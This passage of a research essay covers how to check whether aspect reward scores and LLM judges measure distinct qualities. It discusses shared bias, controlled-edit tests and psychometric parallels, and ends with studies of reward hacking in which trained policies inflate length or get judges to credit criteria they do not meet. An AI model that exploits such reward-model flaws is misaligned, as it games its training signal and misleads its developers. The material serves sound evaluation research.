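A systematic error in the overall reward does not affect the choice if no candidate shares it. If $H$ overvalued a confident tone instead of length, neither candidate would gain from it, and $X_1$ would win by .40 to .30. The overall reward would still have the tone bias, but the rule would not add to it.

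Personnel psychologists came to the same conclusions about choosing hiring tests. They keep the tests that best predict a criterion such as supervisors' ratings of job performance. In *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, Gottfredson (1991) writes that a less reliable criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a more reliable one if the sample is large enough and both criteria measure the same kind of performance. Citing Brogden and Taylor (1950), Gottfredson adds that a bias in the criterion distorts the choice only if it correlates with the tests. It is hard in practice to find out whether a bias correlates with the tests.

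Repeating the measurement won't reveal such a bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but favoured one position in the prompt. Position moved their choices 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively, away from an even split. Repetition is even less informative for a trained reward model.

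### Choosing the candidate that disagrees most

Agreement with the overall reward can be a sign of shared bias, but keeping the candidate that disagrees with it most can select a useless or harmful score. Under that rule, a random number would beat $X_1$, a good factuality score, because it agrees with $H$ on 50% of pairs, which is less than $X_1$ does. A score that ranked the least factual responses highest would beat both, because it would agree with $H$ on only 33% of pairs.

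Some candidates that disagree are very useful, however. Consider a third factuality score with a bias towards short responses, $X_3 = .6F - .8L$. It agrees with $H$ on 42% of pairs, so selection by agreement would discard it. Yet the two length biases almost cancel in the sum:

$$H + X_3 = 1.1F - .1L + \varepsilon$$

This total correlates with factuality at .90, compared with .78 for $H + X_1$. Opposite biases of this kind occurred in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, where policies trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

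Neither rule can reliably find $X_3$, because the amount of agreement does not reveal its cause. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this limit. They write each judge's score as true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$, leaving aside constants for each prompt. Take any feature $h$ of the responses, such as length, and define

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

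Every score stays the same, since $q' + e_j' = q + e_j$. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores, or from the disagreements among them, whether $h$ is part of quality or an error that all the judges share. The judges may agree closely and still share a large error. They may also disagree widely because of separate errors that mostly cancel when the developer averages the scores.

The invented example has the same ambiguity. $H$ correlates with $X_1$ at .40 and with $X_2$ at .86, and the two candidates correlate at .48. If $X_2$ measured factuality perfectly, and $H$ and $X_1$ measured it imperfectly with unrelated errors, $H$ and $X_1$ would correlate at $.86 \times .48 = .41$, almost the same as the observed .40. A developer with only these three correlations could easily believe that $X_2$ was the perfect score. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence beyond the scores, such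 as human checks of the facts.

### The same problem in test construction

Psychologists often shorten a test by keeping the items that correlate most strongly with the total of the other items. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, compared such a method with choosing items to predict an outside criterion. They took ten items from a 20-item depression questionnaire that 242 patients had completed and selected five by each method. One item was in both sets. The items selected for internal consistency had a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) of .80, and their total correlated .33 with a clinical diagnosis. The items selected for prediction had an alpha of only .63, but their total correlated .40 with the diagnosis, as high as the full questionnaire.

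They appear to have selected and tested the items on the same patients, so some of the difference may be luck. But there is a good reason to expect it. For $k$ items with equal variance, the total correlates with the criterion at

$$\frac{k\,\bar r_c}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,\bar r_i}}$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average correlation between an item and the criterion, and $\bar r_i$ is the average correlation between items. Five items with $\bar r_c = .25$ give .32 if they correlate .50 with one another and .40 if they correlate .25. Similar items mostly repeat the same information.

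Selecting for consistency can also narrow what a test covers. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, had an algorithm choose health questions that measured a common factor as strongly as possible. Of the 15 questions it chose about healthy behaviour, 12 were about nutrition and none was about hygiene or the effects of drugs. When the researchers also required broad coverage, the chosen questions covered more topics and mostly remained consistent enough. They had no outside measure of health to test whether the broader version predicted anything better. A developer could narrow a "helpfulness" rubric in the same way by keeping only the criteria that agree with the majority.

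In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described a related problem, the attenuation paradox: making a test more reliable can make it less valid. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) describes an explanation that Tucker published in 1946. If equally difficult items became perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all, and the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. Likewise, ten rubric criteria that always pass or fail together can distinguish only two levels of quality.

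Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the usual correlation coefficient is unsuitable for studying the paradox. With a coefficient that allows for curved relationships, the paradox remained but was smaller, and Lord thought people often greatly overestimated its extent in real tests. *Resolving the attenuation paradox* also notes that reliability and validity rise together up to a point. Some agreement among aspect scores is therefore no cause for concern.

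Developers usually train an overall reward on people's choices, whereas a test total is the sum of the candidate scores. Agreement with an overall reward can therefore provide some evidence from outside those scores, which agreement with a test total cannot. An overall reward is more like a flawed criterion. Psychologists call a criterion contaminated if it includes something irrelevant and deficient if it omits something relevant. An overall reward could easily be both, for instance if it rewards length and ignores errors that annotators rarely notice.

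The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) gives an example of contamination. A supervisor who knows that an employee did very well on a reasoning test may rate that employee's decisions more highly, which makes the test look like a better predictor than it is. McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* uses "criterion contamination" more narrowly, for a criterion that draws on the predictor itself.

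Selection by agreement can copy the overall reward's biases when developers build that reward from aspect ratings and then use it to select among the same aspects. If the overall reward were the average of four unrelated scores with equal variance, each score would correlate .50 with it and agree with it on 67% of pairs. All four would beat $X_1$, even if they were random numbers.

### Is an aspect unrelated to overall preference useless?

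The rule is justified if the goal of training is to produce responses people prefer and the overall reward measures preference with only random error, because an aspect unrelated to preference then has no value for training. If people really do want longer answers, length belongs in the target and $X_2$ is an excellent choice, though the developer would still have to stop calling it a factuality score. Gottfredson likewise accepts that researchers who only want to predict an outcome can be less concerned with what their measure means, provided they can check its predictions.

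In practice, the overall reward may differ systematically from human preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of responses correlated on average at +.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −.12 with people's choices. The paper traces the problem partly to training data in which these features differ between chosen and rejected responses. An aspect score that rewarded such features would therefore agree more with the models and less with people. The +.36 can't be compared directly with the threshold of .125 in the invented example, which depends on the candidates, but it shows that biases in trained models are not always tiny.

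A score that correlates weakly with the overall reward can still add useful information. In the study by Smits and colleagues, the method that selected items for prediction kept the item that correlated least with both the diagnosis and the rest of the questionnaire. That item apparently contributed information the others lacked. $X_3$ is a more extreme case, since it correlates negatively with the overall reward but greatly improves the total. Incremental validity, which is what a score adds to those already in use, would be a more suitable rule for such cases.

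Some important aspects correlate weakly with the overall reward because the problems they detect are rare. Suppose 1% of medical answers contain a dangerous dosage error, and each error lowers the overall reward by two standard deviations. A perfect detector of these errors would correlate with the overall reward at only about .20. If annotators missed half the errors, so that the average drop was one standard deviation, the correlation would be about .10. Selection by agreement would then probably discard the detector in favour of almost any general measure of style.

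### How much error do reward models and judges share?

The risk depends on how often the overall reward and the candidates make the same errors. An older study by Eisenstein and colleagues provides direct evidence for trained reward models. They had one reward model pick the best of several responses and had others score its choice. Models from the same pretraining run as the first gave the choice higher scores than models from other runs did, and the gap persisted in larger models. An aspect score built on the same base model as the overall reward may therefore have an unearned advantage in a test of agreement.

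Not all error is shared, though. The ten heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* gave noticeably different scores despite sharing a frozen model and training data. To the extent that these differences come from randomness in training and change how responses rank, selection by agreement tolerates them well.

There is more evidence about language models used as judges or test-takers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models did this more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were individually more accurate. Some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions. But the pattern suggests that an overall reward and its candidates could share more errors if they were all replaced with stronger models.

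*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no reasoning. On the wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to make mistakes on different cases.

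Faulty human labels could explain some of this. If a label is wrong and every judge is right, the judges all appear to make the same error. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the human labels looks exactly like an error common to all the judges. One would also expect many of the wrong labels to be among the judges' confident "errors".

A comparison with human raters helps distinguish between the explanations. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses.

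| | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | A human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | .38 | .18 | .50 |
| Turns in a dialogue | .57 | .39 | .36 |

For the dialogue turns, human raters agreed with one another no better than the judges agreed with the labels, so noisy labels could explain much of the gap. For the essays, the humans agreed with one another far better, which suggests that the judges share some error. Part of that error is harsher grading. Harshness that lowers every score equally would not change which response wins, so these figures may overstate the shared error that matters for selection.

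Adding more judges gives little protection against shared error. Afrin and Shihab note that $J$ judges with equal error variance, whose errors correlate at $\rho$ on average, are worth only

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of .944 to .972 when they sampled the same Qwen3 judge repeatedly, and .664 to .706 for MiniMax judges. Five votes are then worth about 1.0 independent vote from Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 from MiniMax. High correlations are unsurprising when one model votes several times, but juries that mixed model families also fell short of the accuracy that independent errors would have given them.

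Judges can agree on how two responses compare on individual qualities and still disagree about which is better overall. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes two judges with severe position bias and any comparison in which a judge's answer changed with the order of the responses. Agreement was much lower for factual accuracy (64.2%) than for harmfulness (91.5%).

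The judges differed in how much each attribute affected their overall choice. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The aspect scores that pass selection will therefore depend on which judge's overall choice the developer uses, even if all the judges agree on the aspects.

Length may be a less typical example of shared bias than it used to be. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and found correlations below .011 for all 21 judges. With the benchmark's 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about .02, so values this close to zero may partly reflect how they computed the correlation. Yang and colleagues tested length more directly by padding answers with an innocuous fixed text. Their measure of verbosity bias was .55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and still about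 .13 for the MiniMax judges.

The direction of a length bias can also change with the data. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose response tended to be the preferred one in the Nectar dataset but the rejected one in PPE Best-of-K. An overall reward would favour a score like $X_2$ if it learned the first pattern and one like $X_3$ if it learned the second.

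## Can controlled edits show what correlations cannot?

Controlled edits can show whether a quality affects a score, which correlations can only suggest. A developer changes one quality of a response, keeps everything else the same, and compares the scores before and after. In the invented example with two factuality scores, $X_2$ agreed with the overall reward far better than $X_1$ did. Adding a paragraph of repetition to a few answers would have revealed $X_2$'s length bias.

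Testing with controlled edits fits a definition of validity that breaks with the correlational tradition. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argued that a test measures an attribute validly if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. Correlations can be evidence of this causal link, but on this view they don't constitute validity. The definition also makes validity a property of the test, whereas Messick made it a judgment about how people interpret and use the scores.

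The difference matters when two qualities of a text share a cause. Writers who know a subject tend to be both accurate and confident, so a tone detector labelled "factuality" would correlate with factuality. Replacing a correct date with a wrong one in the same confident sentence wouldn't change the detector's score, so by the causal definition it is an invalid measure of factuality, however high the correlation.

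An aspect score must do more than respond to its own aspect, though. Factuality affects $X_2 = .6F + .8L$, so $X_2$ meets the causal condition even though length affects it more. A developer who wants distinct scores must also require that other qualities have little or no effect on each score.

Psychologists can rarely test such claims directly, because they cannot temporarily lower a person's intelligence without changing anything else about the person. Changing a single attribute of a text is much easier.

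### An edit-by-score table

Researchers edit one quality of a response at a time and record how every aspect score changes. The numbers below are invented. Each entry is the average change in a score, measured in standard deviations of that score among responses to the same prompt.

| Edit | Factuality score | Completeness score | Clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a correct date with a wrong one | −.80 | −.05 | .00 |
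| Delete a required point | −.50 | −.90 | +.05 |
| Scramble the order of sentences | −.10 | −.05 | −.70 |
| Add a paragraph of repetition | +.40 | +.10 | −.20 |

The diagonal entries, from the wrong date under factuality to the scrambled sentences under clarity, should be large, and most other entries should be near zero. The completeness score comes close to this pattern. The factuality score falls when a date is wrong, but it also falls when someone deletes a true statement and rises when someone adds repetition, so it probably rises with length. The −.20 for repetition under clarity is reasonable, because repetition does make an answer less clear.

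The correlation between factuality and completeness scores in a multitrait-multimethod matrix is the same in both directions, so it can't show which score is reacting to the wrong aspect. The edit table can, because it records how each score responds to each type of edit. Here the factuality score reacts to missing content, while the completeness score hardly reacts to false content, so the developer knows to repair the factuality score. The table also doesn't need a second scoring method, but someone has to confirm what each edit changed.

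The correlation of .80 between the invented heads in the earlier example could have arisen in two very different ways. Each score might measure only its own quality, with the two qualities correlated at .80. Or the qualities might be unrelated, with each score picking up half as much of the other quality as of its own:

$$s_F = T_F + .5\,T_C, \qquad s_C = .5\,T_F + T_C$$

$$\operatorname{Corr}(s_F, s_C) = \frac{.5 + .5}{1 + .25} = .80$$

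A developer with only the two scores can't use their correlation to tell these cases apart. An edit that lowers factuality separates them, because the completeness score stays the same in the first case and falls half as far as the factuality score in the second.

Edits can also reveal a bias that every scoring method shares, which a table of correlations cannot. But researchers have to think of the bias and write an edit that tests for it. They also have to decide whether the edited feature is part of the quality being measured, an ambiguity that Afrin and Shihab showed the scores cannot resolve.

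Entries in the same row are easier to compare than entries in the same column, because they all show the effect of the same edit. Edits in different rows may differ in severity. For example, one wrong date may be a much smaller fault than leaving out half of the answer.

### Degrading one quality at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, published a real table of this kind for LLM judges. They took 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables, and damaged each in 18 ways. GPT-3.5 then rated every version from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The originals scored around 5, so a rating could fall by at most about 4 points. The table gives the average fall for six of the edits and five of the criteria.

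| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Informativeness | No unsupported content | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | 3.65 | 1.16 | .61 | .48 | 1.22 |
| Swap words | 3.36 | 1.74 | .85 | .59 | 1.32 |
| Swap sentences | .17 | .15 | .14 | .16 | .14 |
| Delete a sentence | .02 | .09 | .11 | −.02 | .05 |
| Add unsupported details | .41 | .22 | .23 | 2.17 | 1.18 |
| Contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.41 | 3.68 |

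Contradicting the source lowered the grammar rating by 2.78 points, even though the definition of grammaticality included an instruction to disregard content and meaning. This halo effect was weaker in the other direction, with misspellings lowering the contradiction rating by only 1.22 points.

Swapping whole sentences, which should damage coherence in particular, lowered the coherence rating by .15, while swapping words lowered it by 1.74. Deleting a sentence likewise had almost no effect on the informativeness rating. A developer who looked only at the coherence rating's correlation with human ratings might never notice that the rating barely responds to sentence order.

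Some off-target drops in score are reasonable. A summary that contradicts its source arguably also fails to convey the source's information, so its informativeness score may fall too. Hu and colleagues had expected broader criteria to overlap with narrower ones, such as readability with fluency, and they asked 40 annotators to check a sample. When given detailed definitions, the annotators agreed with the intended design 94.4% of the time about which criteria an edit should affect.

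When Hu and colleagues told the judge to consider only the stated criterion, the improvements were slight and unstable. Even with the criterion left blank, the judge reacted strongly to grammar errors and contradictions. They concluded that this oversensitivity is part of how the model evaluates text by default.

GPT-4 detected more of the relevant edits than GPT-3.5 but also responded more to irrelevant ones. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to grade text by stated criteria, did worst on both and hardly distinguished the criteria. Of the three, it is the most like a trained aspect model, though it writes its ratings as text instead of producing them from separate heads. All three judges are now old, but *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports the same tendency in newer ones, which gave similar scores on every dimension even when a response was plainly weaker on some.

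### Ignoring irrelevant edits and noticing relevant ones

A score that never moves would pass every test for unwanted sensitivity. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two things. Let $J(x)$ be a judge's verdict on text $x$, and let $T$ be an edit. Then

$$S = \Pr[J(Tx) = J(x)] \quad \text{for irrelevant edits}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(Tx) \neq J(x)] \quad \text{for relevant edits}$$

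An ideal judge has $S = R = 1$. An edit is relevant if it changes the correct verdict on the criterion, however small the edit. For example, making a sentence more formal is relevant if the criterion is tone, but not if it is whether the sentence's claim is justified.

The rate at which a judge keeps its verdict after irrelevant edits, $S$, and the rate at which it changes its verdict after relevant ones, $R$, do not limit each other. The proof uses a hypothetical judge that keeps its verdict with probability $s$ after an irrelevant edit and changes it with probability $r$ after a relevant one. Because the two rules apply to different edits, $s$ and $r$ can each take any value from 0 to 1. For example, a judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, so even extensive evidence that judges ignore formatting would not show that they notice errors.

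The proof concerns what is logically possible. For a real judge the two usually trade off, because a judge with a lower threshold for changing its verdict changes it more often after both kinds of edit. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a graded score and chose the threshold themselves, so that every judge had an $S$ of at least .90.

The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for instance from older patients to all patients, and others increased its strength, as in changing "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain". One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them, and others acted as judges. Three human annotators, who did not know which version was the original, decided whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed. Their pairwise agreement was 85%, and they confirmed 246 of the 288 edits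 that were meant to be relevant.

Across seven judges and four domains, $S$ averaged .945 and $R$ averaged .319. The high $S$ results largely from the chosen thresholds, so the gap between the two numbers means less than it seems. The judges changed their verdicts after 31.9% of relevant edits and 5.5% of irrelevant ones, which is a more informative comparison. They detected real changes but missed about two in three. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of .561. The two judges with the lowest $R$ also had the highest $S$, so a stricter threshold may explain part of their poor result.

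| Edit | Type | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | Irrelevant | 8.4% |
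| Change the register | Irrelevant | 5.3% |
| Change the format | Irrelevant | 2.9% |

The judges' average sensitivity was .383 to scope edits and .262 to strength edits, a gap of .121 (95% interval .052 to .189). All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, though one by only .003. The division is not clean, since judges detected removed conditions more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues afterwards tried another grouping of the edits, which explained the differences somewhat better.

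The low figure for removed hedges is a practical concern whichever grouping is right. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score correct answers higher when the answers express no uncertainty. If a factuality score rarely responds to the removal of a hedge, it will do little to counteract that preference.

These results cover a single criterion and come from judges, most of them small or inexpensive models. The measures would work for any aspect score. In a table of edits by scores, $R$ corresponds to the diagonal and $1 - S$ to the other entries.

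Researchers can also keep the response fixed and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 medical conversations. The judge's verdict flipped for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. The paper counts every other case as a failure, which is too strict. If one criterion requires advising the patient to see a doctor and its reversal requires advising against it, a response that never mentions doctors should fail both. Even so, the low rates suggest that the criterion influenced the judge less than its developers would want. This test works only for judges, because a trained head has no written criterion to reverse.

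### Labels that surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues suggest that flaws in the labels of ordinary benchmarks partly explain why those benchmarks have not revealed how many relevant changes judges miss. They trained simple predictors to identify which of two responses the label favoured, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Random guessing would be right half the time.

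| Label set | Labels predicted |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

A fifth set, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses, so it has no comparable figure. For these ratings, agreement beyond chance was only .068.

Correcting a dataset for an obvious bias can leave it with the opposite bias. RewardBench tries to avoid rewarding length by keeping preferred responses no longer than rejected ones. In the released data, a rule that always picks the shorter response is right on 59.7% of pairs.

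Leakage of this kind limits what agreement with the labels can prove. Chen and colleagues propose reporting "validation power", which is human agreement with the labels minus the agreement that surface features alone can achieve. If the difference is close to zero, a high benchmark score doesn't show whether a judge understands the content. The leakage in the public sets is not that severe. Nemotron scores 92.0% on RewardBench, far above the 62.4% that these simple features achieve, so they can't account for most of its accuracy above chance. A predictable label can also be correct, since people may have voted for longer answers on MT-Bench because they contained more of what was needed.

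A controlled edit reduces the problem because the two versions share nearly all their surface features. RM-Bench comes closest to this among the four benchmarks. It has 3,981 pairs, three for each of its 1,327 prompts, so each pair probably compares two responses in the same style. That would explain why surface features predicted so little.

### Correctness and verbosity in a trained reward model

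In one *RM-Bench* example, a small edit makes a correct answer wrong. The original answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the edited version says quantum entanglement. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66.

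That model's score was an overall reward. The test of Nemotron-4-340B, now mainly of historical interest, varied two qualities and recorded two scores, so it is closer to a full table of edits against scores. The correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain, and it failed in mathematics and code.

How the responses were made affects what we can conclude from this result. The chat pairs are controlled edits, in which GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, *RM-Bench* sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. These solutions may also differ in method, notation and explanation, which could add noise to the comparison. The correctness score's errors on these pairs still matter, because a developer would use it on exactly such responses,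 but we can't tell which difference caused them.

The success in safety is also ambiguous. For harmful requests, the right response is GPT-4o's refusal and the wrong one comes from an uncensored Llama model, so the two differ in author, tone and content. A score that was simply higher for refusals would do well on these requests but badly on the domain's 157 harmless prompts, where the right response is to help.

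The style edits also differed in size between domains. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. In chat, this cut correct answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40, but in code only from 628 to 503. A small change in a reward model's score on code could therefore reflect the small edit rather than low sensitivity to verbosity. To compare domains, a developer would have to divide each change in score by the size of the edit, or choose edits of similar size.

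### Edits that change two qualities at once

Asking a language model to change one quality "and nothing else" doesn't guarantee that it will. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when they asked for an unrelated change. They wanted to estimate the average effect of an attribute on a trained reward model's score,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

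where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of a response that differ only in whether they have the attribute. If one version is an original with typos and the other a rewrite without them, the difference includes the effect of the typos.

Their solution is to rewrite the text twice and compare the first rewrite with a second that restores the original attribute. GPT-4o produced both versions, so neither has the original's typos. In one example, a film review that started with a vowel and contained many typos scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the initial vowel has no effect, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowers the score by 2 points.

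The second rewrite cancels unwanted changes under two assumptions. These changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else. Fixing typos meets the first assumption because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Changing completeness probably does not, because adding missing points makes an answer longer and removing points makes it shorter, so the second rewrite doesn't cancel the effect of length.

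For qualities that meet the assumptions, the correction can change the conclusion. Reber and colleagues compared it with a simpler method, which takes the difference in average reward between responses with and without an attribute. Across several leading reward models of the time, the simpler method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may arise because better responses in the evaluation data are longer. The same explanation would fit the positive correlation with length in the overcorrected Skywork model that Fein and colleagues tested.

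Reber and colleagues also examined a model meant to remove an earlier model's length bias. The improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity. An edit-by-score table would show such a side effect even if no one was looking for it.

These effects were all measured on overall rewards, but the same rewrites could test every output of a multi-objective model. Rewriting is the main cost, and scoring 19 outputs instead of one adds almost nothing. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Developers should also report the two directions separately, because making a good answer worse may change a score much more than making a bad answer better.

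When rewriting twice can't separate length from content, a second edit can help. In the invented table, deleting a required point lowered the factuality score by .50. If deleting a redundant passage of the same length lowered it by .45, only about .05 would be due to the missing point, assuming the effects add. The comparison works only if the passage really is redundant, which is hard to ensure.

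Chen and colleagues tried to pad sentences without changing what they claimed, but their model added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a new claim. In the first batch, annotators judged that 67.4% of 46 padded sentences had changed the claim. Better prompts didn't solve the problem. A programmed filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%, but one of the three annotators still thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim.

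The researchers excluded both kinds of edit that added length because they fell below a minimum level of agreement set in advance. This was the right decision, but it means that the $S$ of .945 covers only format, register and word order, and provides no evidence that the judges ignore length.

Some qualities cannot be edited separately, however careful the editor is. For example, a wrong date near the start of a biography can contradict a later sentence, which makes the answer actually less coherent. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) allows for this by defining an ideal edit as one that changes a single attribute together with whatever follows from the change. By that definition, a small fall in the coherence score would be correct. The developer could use human ratings of the edited versions to estimate how large a fall to expect.

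### Related writers and unnatural text

The model that writes the edits may resemble the model under test. GPT-4 wrote 14 of the 18 kinds of edit that Hu and colleagues used, wrote or improved many of the original texts, and was also one of the judges. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models favour text from their own base model, so a judge might react to the loss of familiar wording as well as to the quality the edit damaged.

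The remaining four kinds of edit offer a partial check because simple rules, not a language model, produced them. Misspelling and swapping words still lowered GPT-3.5's rating for contradiction by 1.22 and 1.32 points, so the confusion between criteria can't be only a reaction to edits written by a language model. When no rule can make the edit, it is safer to have one model write it and an unrelated model judge it, as Chen and colleagues did.

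Training on edits carries a related risk. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trained its model partly on rewrites in which a language model had changed one attribute, and acknowledges that these only approximate ideal edits. A model tested on rewrites from the same source it was trained on might pass by recognising typical signs of degraded text. The test should use a different writer and different kinds of error.

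Edited text can also be too odd for the results to generalize well to normal use. In examples from Hu and colleagues, "talk about it" becomes "interflow about it", and a tablet "can be got cheaper by him". Current policies hardly ever write like this. A reward model trained on fluent responses has seen few such sentences, so all its scores might fall together on garbled text even if they are distinct on ordinary answers. Conversely, a factuality head could detect every crudely altered date but miss the plausible mistakes that a strong policy makes.

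Most of the studies above lacked either control or realism. The wrong mathematics solutions in *RM-Bench* contain natural mistakes but differ from the right ones in unknown ways. The changes made to the damaged summaries are known, but the results often read unnaturally. Developers could get closer to both control and realism by having a person correct a single mistake that the policy actually made and leave the rest of the response alone. The score for the affected quality should then rise, and the other scores should stay about the same.

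## Do distinct scores stay distinct when a model is trained on them?

Two scores that are distinct before training may not stay distinct during it. Researchers estimate convergent and discriminant validity on responses from one policy, but training then changes that policy. High-scoring responses become more common, including those that score high because of a flaw that several scores share. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

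*Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this dependence by defining a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward on behaviour sampled from a base policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that this correlation does not limit how wrong the proxy can be on behaviour the base policy never shows. For example, a factuality head might give high scores to invented citations. If the base policy never invents any, this flaw does not affect correlations computed from its responses.

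Recomputing the correlation after training may not reveal the problem either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of reinforcement learning agents in four environments, found that the correlation between proxy and true reward was lower for trained agents than for early ones. The correlation was still high, yet reward hacking occurred.

### How two scores can rise together

The numbers in this example are invented. Let $L$ be a response's length in thousands of characters, and let the factuality and completeness scores be

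$$s_F = T_F + .5L, \qquad s_C = T_C + .5L$$

where the true qualities $T_F$ and $T_C$ have variance 1 and are unrelated to each other and to length. Before training, responses average 2,000 characters with a standard deviation of 400. Length then adds only $.5^2 \times .4^2 = .04$ to each score's variance, so the two scores correlate at $.04/1.04 = .04$. Unlike most of ArmoRM's outputs, they look almost perfectly distinct.

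A developer now trains the policy on the sum of the scores, $T_F + T_C + L$. Writing 1,000 more characters raises the sum as much as improving either quality by one standard deviation, and is probably much easier. Suppose the average length rises to 6,000 characters and neither quality improves. Both scores rise by 2 points, but the effect on the correlations depends on how much the new lengths vary.

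| | Before training | After, lengths vary (SD 2,000) | After, lengths similar (SD 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in each average score | | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Correlation between the scores | .04 | .50 | .04 |
| Correlation of each score with its quality | .98 | .71 | .98 |

If the new responses all have similar lengths, every correlation stays the same after training, because the extra length raises all the scores equally. Pooling equal numbers of old and new responses would reveal the shared bias, because the two scores would then correlate at .51. Developers therefore need to compare average scores between checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) as well as correlations within each one.

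### A judge that became less accurate

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* followed a policy through training in this way. The rewards came from LLM judges checking rubric criteria, so the results are not direct evidence about trained aspect models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria, but its judgments were not used in training.

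The researchers had first tested the judges on the untrained policy's responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Every 25 steps during training, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

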